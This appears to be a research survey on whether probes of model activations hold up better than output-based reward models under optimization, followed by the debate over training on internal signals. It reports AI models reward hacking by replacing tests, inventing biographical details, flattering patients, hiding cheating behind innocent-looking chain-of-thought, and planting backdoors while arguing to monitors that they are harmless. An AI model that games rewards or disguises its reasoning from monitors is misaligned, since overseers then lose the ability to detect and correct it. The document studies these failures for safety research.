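| Reinforcement learning on a probe score | Wording that the probe misjudges, and drift when the reader is live | More evasion the longer bad behaviour earns a higher task reward |
| Gradients through a probe | Failure of the original probe, and broken text after long training | Codes that linear probes miss, if the task rewards use of the concept |

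## Whether internal signals hold up better than output-based reward models

A probe's score can become misleading when it is optimized, and so can the score of an ordinary reward model, which grades finished text. Developers therefore need to know which stays accurate for longer under the same optimization pressure.

### How reward models fail under pressure

Gao and colleagues made the standard measurements for reward models. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. With it they labeled 90,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimized a chat model's answers against a proxy's score, either by selecting the highest-scoring of n answers or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score, with the original model's average set to zero.

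They measured optimization by d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like a distance. The gold score R closely followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the proxy. A larger α makes the gold score climb faster, and a larger β makes it turn down sooner. The second formula can't hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

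The gold score peaks where the slope is zero.

| Method | Distance d at the peak | Gold score at the peak | Distance at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of n | α/(2β) | α²/(4β) | α/β |
| Reinforcement learning | e^(α/β − 1) | β e^(α/β − 1) | e^(α/β) |

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at 1.25 at a divergence of 6.25, which requires sampling about 1,400 answers. The gain would disappear at a divergence of 25, but that would require about 200 billion answers, so in practice nobody would see the whole decline. Reinforcement learning with α = 0.51 and β = 0.17 reaches about the same peak at a divergence of 55 and loses the whole gain at a divergence of about 400.

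These coefficients are only illustrative, but Gao and colleagues found that the gold score both rises and falls over a much larger KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. They concluded that KL is a poor way to compare methods. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

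Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

More training data for the proxy raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training on four times as much data helped, but repeating the same data four times didn't. A larger chat model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

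Later work supports the general pattern but revises some details. In a 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues still describe proxy scores as tracking quality early in training and failing once strong optimization leads to unusual text. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light-tailed scores in two other reward models, which makes rare, enormous errors a less likely cause of the decline. Gao and colleagues had weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss hold up equally well, but Wong and colleagues later found that accuracy before training poorly predicted how well a monitor held up.

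### Partial curves for probe scores

Fel and colleagues come fairly close to such a curve with their harmfulness reward, which they computed using a difference of means on a frozen copy of the model. Harmfulness fell below 0.05 within 10 updates on Mistral and 20 on Llama. They varied the reward's strength 24-fold on each model. Every strength they tried from 0.25 to 4 on Mistral and from 0.25 to 3 on Llama produced a checkpoint that passed their tests of ability and helpfulness, with harmfulness of at most 0.09.

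Harmfulness didn't rise again in the long runs, but the models answered far fewer safe requests. A developer who cared about both harmlessness and helpfulness would have seen overall performance peak and then decline. However, Fel and colleagues used one random seed per setting and reported these results by number of updates and reward strength, so readers can't tell at what divergence the peak occurred.

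Yeung and Ramaswamy's arithmetic probe mainly shows the decline, since its score kept rising while the models' accuracy fell. Gao and colleagues' formulas let a developer predict the peak for reward models in their setup, but neither experiment gives a formula for predicting it for a new probe.

Applying the probe to the model being trained would also make such a curve harder to interpret, because a rising score could reflect either new text or a new encoding of the same text. Researchers would need to plot the score from the original model's activations as well.

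### Reasons to expect a difference

The two kinds of signal overlap. Gao and colleagues' reward models were language models with an added output for the score. A probe on a frozen copy of the chat model has much the same structure, except that the copy's other weights haven't been trained for scoring. Freezing the copy protects the probe from representation evasion, but this gives it no advantage over a separate reward model, which has the same protection.

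A better argument is that activations may contain information missing from the text. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz use honesty as an example, since an answer alone rarely reveals whether the model represents it as true. This advantage applies mostly when the score is read from the model being trained, rather than from a frozen copy. Suppose a model learns during training that a certain kind of program always fails, yet tells the user that it works. Its activations might represent the failure, but a frozen copy has only the text and what it learned before then. Using a frozen copy makes the score harder to manipulate, but gives up some access to what the trained model represents. It probably gives up little early in training, when the two models are nearly identical.

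Internal signals are most clearly useful when a requirement concerns how a model reaches its answer. Fel and colleagues point out that an outside judge can see that a résumé mentions gender, but not whether the screening model's rating depends on it. A developer could test this without internal signals by changing the gender on the résumé and comparing the ratings. That works well when the substitution is clean, but it is harder to test for a diffuse influence such as flattery this way.

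The main argument against probes is that they are small and trained on little data. Wehner and Fritz fitted each probe to 500 answers, while Gao and colleagues' reward models needed far more data, 2,000 comparisons, to do better than guessing. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because fitting one direction takes fewer examples than adjusting a whole network. But 500 answers can't cover much of the odd text that optimization may produce.

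A live probe also gives the model a way to lower its score without changing the text. This makes the probe more vulnerable than a reward model, although this route may be unnecessary if the model can produce text that the scorer misjudges. Output-based scorers misjudge text in many ways. Wang and colleagues argue that training on an AI judge's ratings passes on the judge's blind spots and style preferences.

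### Errors with and without a pattern

Wong and colleagues compared a probe with a language-model judge in their programming tasks, where a model could pass by replacing the tests. The judge, Qwen3-235B, rated each answer from 0 to 10 for signs of cheating. Its prompt described the evaluation and reward hacking in general, without mentioning the loophole. An answer above the threshold lost 3 points, whichever monitor flagged it.

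With either monitor, the model learned to hack in most runs. Models trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than the original model, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. Both did much worse than models trained without the loophole.

Accuracy was only part of the problem. Before training, the judge was right 86% of the time and the probe 76%, yet the simulated monitors with random errors did at least as well at 90% and even at 70% accuracy. Monitors with the same accuracy can still create different incentives because they differ in how many hacks they catch. The next table gives the average reward for each choice, again assuming that honest attempts solve about 35% of problems.

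| Monitor | Hacks caught | False alarms | Reward for a hack | Reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 51% | 10% | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.4 | 0.65 |

The 90% monitor made honesty the better choice, so its success isn't surprising. The 70% monitor is stronger evidence that random errors are harder to exploit, because it worked at least as well as the judge despite leaving hacking with a much larger advantage over honesty than the judge did. However, most runs with the real monitors ended in hacking, so a monitor could match them without working well.

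Results with other judges support the same conclusion. Before training, GLM 5.1, a more capable model than Qwen, was right about as often (85%). But after training, models solved 19.4% of problems with GLM as the judge and 12.7% with Qwen. Letting the judges reason before answering helped Qwen but made GLM worse.

Adding more judges may not help much. In three of the runs that Qwen monitored, its accuracy dropped by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training dropped by 30% to 34%. The model had apparently found weaknesses that the judges share.

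Hacking depended on the difficulty of the task as well as on the monitor. When Wong and colleagues replaced hard programming problems with easier ones, the share of unmonitored runs that learned to hack fell from 100% to 60%. Hacking also fell in runs with a probe or a judge. Extending the runs on easier problems from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier problems had not simply delayed the hacking.

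### Where a probe and a text scorer gave different results

Wong and colleagues then improved both monitors for two other tasks. They lowered the thresholds to catch more bad answers and used easier training examples. They also dropped answers the probe flagged instead of penalizing them, and replaced the original judge with a more capable one.

Both approaches worked in medical chat, where a model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. Compared with unmonitored training, the probe reduced this behaviour by 22 percentage points and the judge by 23, which brought it down to the level seen in training without the loophole. The probe achieved this with an AUROC of only 0.65. At the chosen threshold, it caught 75% of the sycophantic answers in a test set and wrongly flagged 48% of the others. Flagged answers were dropped from training rather than penalized, so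 false alarms removed some training data but didn't teach the model to avoid good answers.

The biography task gave very different results. Its reward weighted the number of factual claims twice as heavily as the share that were true, so models learned to invent details. Wong and colleagues counted a biography as a hack if it scored above 0.7 for detail and a Wikipedia excerpt supported fewer than 20% of its claims. The improved judge reduced the rate of such biographies by 86 points, and the improved probe reduced it by 9.

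| Training | Detail score (0 to 1) | Claims with support |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 23% |
| Without the loophole | 0.37 | 49% |
| With the loophole, no monitor | 0.96 | 11% |
| With the improved probe | 0.88 | 11% |
| With the improved judge | 0.40 | 32% |

The judge prevented large amounts of invented detail, but about two thirds of the remaining claims still lacked support, so its 86-point success doesn't mean that the biographies became reliable.

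The probe was trained on an existing hallucination dataset. It caught 68% of the bad biographies in a test set, but only about 30% of those that appeared during the model's training. It also wrongly flagged 32% of the acceptable biographies in the test set, so it may have been little better than chance during the model's training. Another probe, trained on biographies from models that had learned the hack, reached an AUROC of 0.92 on a small test set. Wong and colleagues didn't use this second probe in the model's training, so the failure may be due more to the first probe's data than to probes in general. Prasad and colleagues had more success with hallucination probes trained on graded claims from the same model the probes monitored.

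Fel and colleagues found an advantage for the internal signal when they tried to reduce harmful answers. They compared their reward, which came from a frozen copy of the model, with two methods that used StrongREJECT, a judge that grades the text. One was DPO, trained on fixed pairs of the original model's most and least harmful answers. The other was RAFT, which repeatedly samples several answers from the current model and trains it to imitate the best one. Each table cell gives the result for Mistral, then Llama.

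| Training signal | Harmfulness, new prompts | Harmfulness after a forced compliant opening | New safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73, 0.72 | 0.77, 0.76 | 91%, 89% |
| Text judge with DPO | 0.38, 0.52 | 0.62, 0.42 | 91%, 90% |
| Text judge with RAFT | 0.24, 0.69 | 0.75, 0.61 | 86%, 84% |
| Internal reward | 0.01, 0.03 | 0.02, 0.03 | 67%, 81% |

Training on the internal reward reduced harm far more than training on StrongREJECT's judgments did, but it also reduced help with safe requests more. The harm result is more convincing because StrongREJECT also measured the outcome, which should have favoured the models trained on its judgments. The original harmfulness probe worked about equally well after all three methods, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.87.

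Still, this comparison mainly measures how strongly each method changed the model. The text-based methods left much of the harmful behaviour in place, but they didn't exploit the judge and then collapse. RAFT had little to learn from if all four sampled answers were harmful, which may explain why it barely changed Llama. The internal-reward method scored every token and used reinforcement learning. Using StrongREJECT as the reward in the same reinforcement-learning procedure might have worked much better than DPO or RAFT.

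### A closer match on toxicity

Wehner and Fritz used the same training method for both signals. They had Gemma 3 1B, before any alignment training, write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic internet comments. They used either a text classifier or a probe to pick the most and least toxic reply to each comment, then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. In another version, they averaged the scores of ten probes.

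| Source of the pairs | Toxic replies | AUROC, older probes not used in training | AUROC, newly fitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The original model gave toxic replies 23% of the time, so all three versions improved on it. The differences among them are small for a test with 100 prompts and one random seed. The test also favoured the version trained with the text classifier, because the same classifier had chosen that version's training pairs, labelled the probes' training data and graded the final replies. That version's 11% could mean that it was less toxic, or that it better exploited the classifier's mistakes. Wehner and Fritz had not expected probes to do better than the classifier on toxicity, which is usually visible in the text.

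Their more surprising result is that toxicity stayed easier to detect after training on probe-selected pairs. They suggest that DPO preserves the features that distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones. But the DPO loss is computed only from the probabilities of the replies, not from the activations, so it doesn't directly encourage the model to preserve what a probe detects. The drop from 0.87 to 0.77 for newly fitted probes after classifier-based training is also odd, because a new probe should match an old one given enough data. The drop may reflect noise or too few toxic replies to learn from.

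This experiment also put little optimization pressure on the probes. The researchers chose all the pairs before training, so the model got no reward for finding new replies that fooled a probe or for changing its activations.

Wehner and Fritz tested a more direct use of the probe by adding its score to the loss while the model learned to predict toxic comments. The comments were fixed, so a score based on their text could not have helped, and the probe's score could change only if the model encoded them differently. Ordinary training raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, and adding the probe penalty reduced this to 35%, whether they used one probe or ten. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate than after ordinary training, but newly fitted ones had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.97, so refitting was enough to restore detection.

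### Were the comparisons fair?

None of these experiments gave the two signals the same data, reader and optimization pressure.

| Experiment | Pressure | Data behind each signal | Model reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Same penalty and training method for code, but different thresholds | Probe: labelled examples from other tasks. Judge: a written description, with a threshold set on the task itself | Probe: 4 billion parameters. Judge: 235 billion or more |
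| Fel and colleagues | Reinforcement learning with many settings, against DPO and RAFT with one setting each | Probe direction: labelled harmful and safe answers. Judge: its own earlier training | Probe: 7 to 8 billion. Judge: 2 billion |
| Wehner and Fritz | Same DPO procedure | Probe: 500 answers labelled by the classifier. Classifier: its own earlier training | Probe: 1 billion. Classifier: a smaller model |

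Model size could explain much of the disagreement, because the signal from the larger model did better on both tasks. On biographies that was the judge, which was at least 50 times as large as the model that the probe read, and on harmfulness it was the internal signal. A larger model may represent harm or falsehood more accurately, whether developers use its written verdict or its activations. Wong and colleagues' more capable judges also held up better than the original one.

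Differences in compute make it harder to choose a fair comparison between a probe and a judge. A probe on the live model adds almost no compute to training, while a judge with hundreds of billions of parameters has to process every answer. A developer with a fixed budget might reasonably compare a small probe with a small judge, or spend the savings on more labelled examples for the probe.

A cleaner experiment would start with copies of one model and a single set of labelled answers. Researchers could fit a probe to one frozen copy and train all the weights of another as a reward model, then use each score as the reward in the same reinforcement-learning procedure. Another run, with the probe applied to the model being trained, would measure the effect of using its current activations. If a separate grader scored the answers throughout training, plotting its scores against √KL would show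 which signal leads to the higher peak and how quickly scores decline under each.

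## The dispute over training on internal signals

Some researchers would object to training on a probe even if it remained more accurate under optimization than any reward model. They would object because developers also need a way to check whether training has worked, and a probe used as the reward may no longer provide a reliable check.

### The case against

The best-known statement of this view is Zvi Mowshowitz's March 2025 newsletter essay, *The Most Forbidden Technique*. Mowshowitz argues that developers should train a model only on its output, never on the method that produced the output or on what interpretability techniques reveal about that method. He and others base this argument on three premises.

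1. Overseers need signals that training has not shaped.
2. Training on a signal teaches a model to satisfy it without acquiring the property it stood for.
3. The damage may go unnoticed, because the signal that would have revealed it no longer works, and it may spread to other tools.

Developers should therefore reserve internal signals for auditing. Eliezer Yudkowsky made much the same argument in 2022, writing that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," a line that Mowshowitz repeats.

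Mowshowitz was responding to an OpenAI experiment by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They used one language model to monitor another's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. On programming tasks, this could detect cheating far better than monitoring the model's actions and outputs alone. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the model at first became more capable and cheated no more than before. With further training, it learned to cheat while writing innocent-looking reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks this order is typical, because honest behaviour is easier to find even though fooling the monitor earns the most reward.

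The result is less informative about probes than about written reasoning. The monitor used in training could read the model's reasoning but not its code edits. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (April 2026) summarizes a comment by Josh Levy, who points out that the model therefore only had to clean up its reasoning and could leave the cheating unchanged. Most of the probes described so far, however, scored the answer itself.

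The same post describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide backdoors in code. The model used its reasoning to plan subtler backdoors when it faced a monitor that was given only the code. When it faced a monitor that was also given the reasoning, it used the reasoning to argue that the backdoors were harmless. Reasoning no longer improved its success when it had to fool both monitors at once.

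### The replies

Neel Nanda gave the main reply in February 2026, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Nanda works on interpretability at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the monitor experiments with Wong and Engels. He defends research on such training but leaves open whether laboratories should use it on their most capable models. He argues that every training method optimizes some proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no reason in principle to allow this for outputs but forbid it for internals. Internals may also contain information that outputs lack, such as whether a model behaved well only because someone was watching.

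Nanda also argues that a training signal need not be unbreakable. The probe has to be very robust if a model can do well at a task only by defeating it, but if honest behaviour does almost as well, the probe only has to be harder to defeat than honest behaviour is to learn. The Countdown results fit this argument, since noticing the pattern in the puzzles earned as much reward as opening the forbidden file.

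Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) goes further, proposing that interpretability should guide training routinely. Its example is a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on this text teaches both habits. Goodfire splits the gradient into the contributions of sparse-autoencoder features, aiming to teach the model the arithmetic without the pirate talk. Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient eventually fails because the model learns the pirate talk another way. Goodfire therefore looks for methods that don't work against gradient descent, and names preventative steering and concept ablation fine-tuning among its inspirations.

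Goodfire suggests keeping audits meaningful by using one set of tools in training and another for testing. Training would use tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders. Testing just before release would use slower ones, such as activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Goodfire calls such solutions hypothetical and concedes that tools based on the same assumption about how models represent concepts may fail together.

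Goodfire sells a platform for designing models in this way, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome of the dispute. Much of the favourable evidence comes from this one company, where Prasad and colleagues and Fel and colleagues did their work. Libon and colleagues are at research institutes in Zurich and Tübingen.

Bronson Schoen replied under Nanda's post that the real issue is whether developers still have a detector they haven't trained on. Developers who train on outputs can still check the written reasoning, and then the activations behind it, but those who train on the activations and see misbehaviour disappear may only have taught the model to disguise its activations, and they have no deeper signal left to check. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools, some of which may still work when others fail. He also doubts that audits based on internals are very useful yet,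 because he doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, accepts that Mowshowitz's argument applies to straightforward training of language models, but makes an exception for systems in which the reward cannot directly change the part that the interpretability tool reads. His example is the human brain. He thinks that believing a friend is suffering affects a person's reward, which then changes the person's desires but not the belief. Language models have no such division, though a frozen reader provides something similar. Byrnes concedes in a later footnote that training would still reinforce a deceptive plan that happened to avoid the alarm. A frozen reader doesn't prevent this semantic evasion either.

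### Does a held-out probe stay independent?

Suppose two probes each miss 10% of deceptive answers, and training on the first eliminates every deceptive answer it catches, leaving only the 10% it misses. If the probes' misses are independent, the second probe catches 90% of the remaining answers. But if 6% of the original deceptive answers escaped both probes, the second misses six in ten of those that remain. Each probe's own miss rate is 10% in both cases, so before training, a developer has to count the answers that both probes miss. Even that count may be too optimistic, because training can produce kinds of deception that the test set doesn't contain.

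Similar tools seem to fail together. The original probes at different layers did so in one of Fel and colleagues' long runs, and the judges did so in Wong and colleagues' experiments. Probes fitted after training have done much better, but they use the same kind of labelled examples as the original probes and read activations that training has changed.

Nanda expects a new probe to detect the concept if the probe used in training stayed fixed. He worries more about refitting the probe during training, because this pushes the model to make the concept unreadable to any probe of that kind. The results so far are mixed. Frequent refitting hid a concept from linear probes in Fel and colleagues' very small network, but not in Libon and colleagues' harmfulness runs.

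The third premise is hardest to answer where developers have no other measure of the behaviour. On Countdown, a log showed whether the model had cheated. Nobody has such a log for a model's motives, which are among the things Nanda hopes to train on.

### Is choosing between training runs also training?

A developer might never use a probe in training but still discard every model that fails a probe-based audit and train another. Mowshowitz counts this as optimization too, because he thinks any use of a monitor's findings that affects any model adds some pressure.

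*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* repeats a calculation by Matt MacDermott which suggests that this pressure is much weaker than training. Suppose 10% of training runs produce an aligned model, and an audit passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Then 9% of all runs produce an aligned model that passes, and another 9% produce a misaligned model that passes. A developer who keeps the first model to pass therefore has a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. If the developer instead trains on the audit, and misaligned models can easily learn to pass it, the chance stays at about 10%.

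The calculation assumes that the developer knows the success rate. Suppose instead that the developer thinks the training methods are equally likely to work 20% of the time or never. A model that passes the audit on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. A model that passes after ten earlier models failed has only a 19% chance, because the failures make it more likely that the methods never work, and one in ten misaligned models passes anyway. An audit result therefore means little unless the developer also reports how many earlier models failed.

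Choosing one of ten models conveys at most 3.3 bits of information about the probe, far less than a gradient through the probe does. But the choice can still favour a model with disguised activations, as can choosing between checkpoints by their probe scores.

The developer's response to a failed audit also matters. Baker and colleagues found two common ways of cheating on tests and closed both loopholes. They warn that closing only the loopholes a monitor finds could push a model towards those the monitor misses, though they had seen no evidence of this. If an environment has ten loopholes and the monitor reveals eight, closing those eight stops the model from exploiting them however it words its reasoning, which a penalty on the reasoning wouldn't guarantee. But a clean audit afterwards is weak evidence of honesty, since the monitor could never detect the other two.

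### Ordinary training changes representations too

Taken literally, the first premise requires something that doesn't exist, because all training can change the activations that a probe reads. Dingeto's probes, for example, failed after further, unrelated training. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues raise a similar concern about chains of thought, which may become harder to monitor with larger models or changes to the training procedure or data. Leaving a probe out of training therefore doesn't guarantee that it will work as an audit, and auditors have to revalidate it either way.

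A weaker premise, that overseers need signals whose errors training has not rewarded, is more defensible. Ordinary drift can break a probe, but it doesn't particularly tend to hide misbehaviour, and auditors can often fix the probe by refitting it. Training on the probe's score, however, can select for bad answers that the probe misses. Wong and colleagues' results with randomly wrong monitors support this distinction.

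One commenter on Nanda's post objected that reward models are close to being probes, and that training on them has not obviously harmed interpretability. But a reward model is normally separate from the model being trained, so this precedent supports training on probes that read a frozen network more than on probes that read the model being trained.

### What laboratories have said

Baker and colleagues recommend against applying strong optimization pressure directly to the chains of thought of frontier models. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) explains that penalizing "bad thoughts" leaves most of the misbehaviour in place and teaches models to hide their intent. The recommendation doesn't rule out weak or indirect pressure.

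The evidence about Anthropic is second-hand. Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Jeffrey Ladish says Anthropic has adopted the same policy. Schoen writes that Anthropic originally optimized chains of thought. Both could be right about different periods.

These statements are about written reasoning, not activations. Goodfire cites *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the idea of using interpretability as a test set. Amodei's proposal does not commit Anthropic to doing so.

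### Three positions

Mowshowitz would never train on internal signals. Nanda wants research now and a decision about frontier models later. Goodfire favours eventually training on internal signals, with separate tools for auditing. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively agrees, but its author would probably not deploy a model caught scheming. The last column lists evidence that should count against each position by its own reasoning.

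| Position | What it allows | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Internal signals for audits only | Unused tools still find deliberately planted misbehaviour after long training against another tool, even when the misbehaviour earns extra reward |
| Research only | Experiments, but no use in frontier models yet | Laboratories adopt the published methods without held-out tests |
| Use with held-out audits | Some tools for training, others for testing | The reserved tools miss the same misbehaviour as the training tools |

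Libon and colleagues present their results as evidence against a categorical ban. The results show that a probe loss can change behaviour and leave a concept readable, but they don't meet the test in the first row. Harmful answers earned the models no reward, so there was little reason to hide them.

Nanda does not think that showing a model has learned to disguise something is enough evidence against the technique itself. Critics would also have to show that the technique fails at its purpose or that it breaks important tools.

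Schoen thinks this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because he expects laboratories to use any method that helps unless someone has already shown that it causes disguise. Nanda considers early use unlikely because changing a frontier laboratory's training systems would be painful. But he conceded that a probe reward without gradients would be only "fairly annoying" to add, and a commenter later estimated that the changes would take a few days at most. Engineering difficulty may not delay the simplest version for long.
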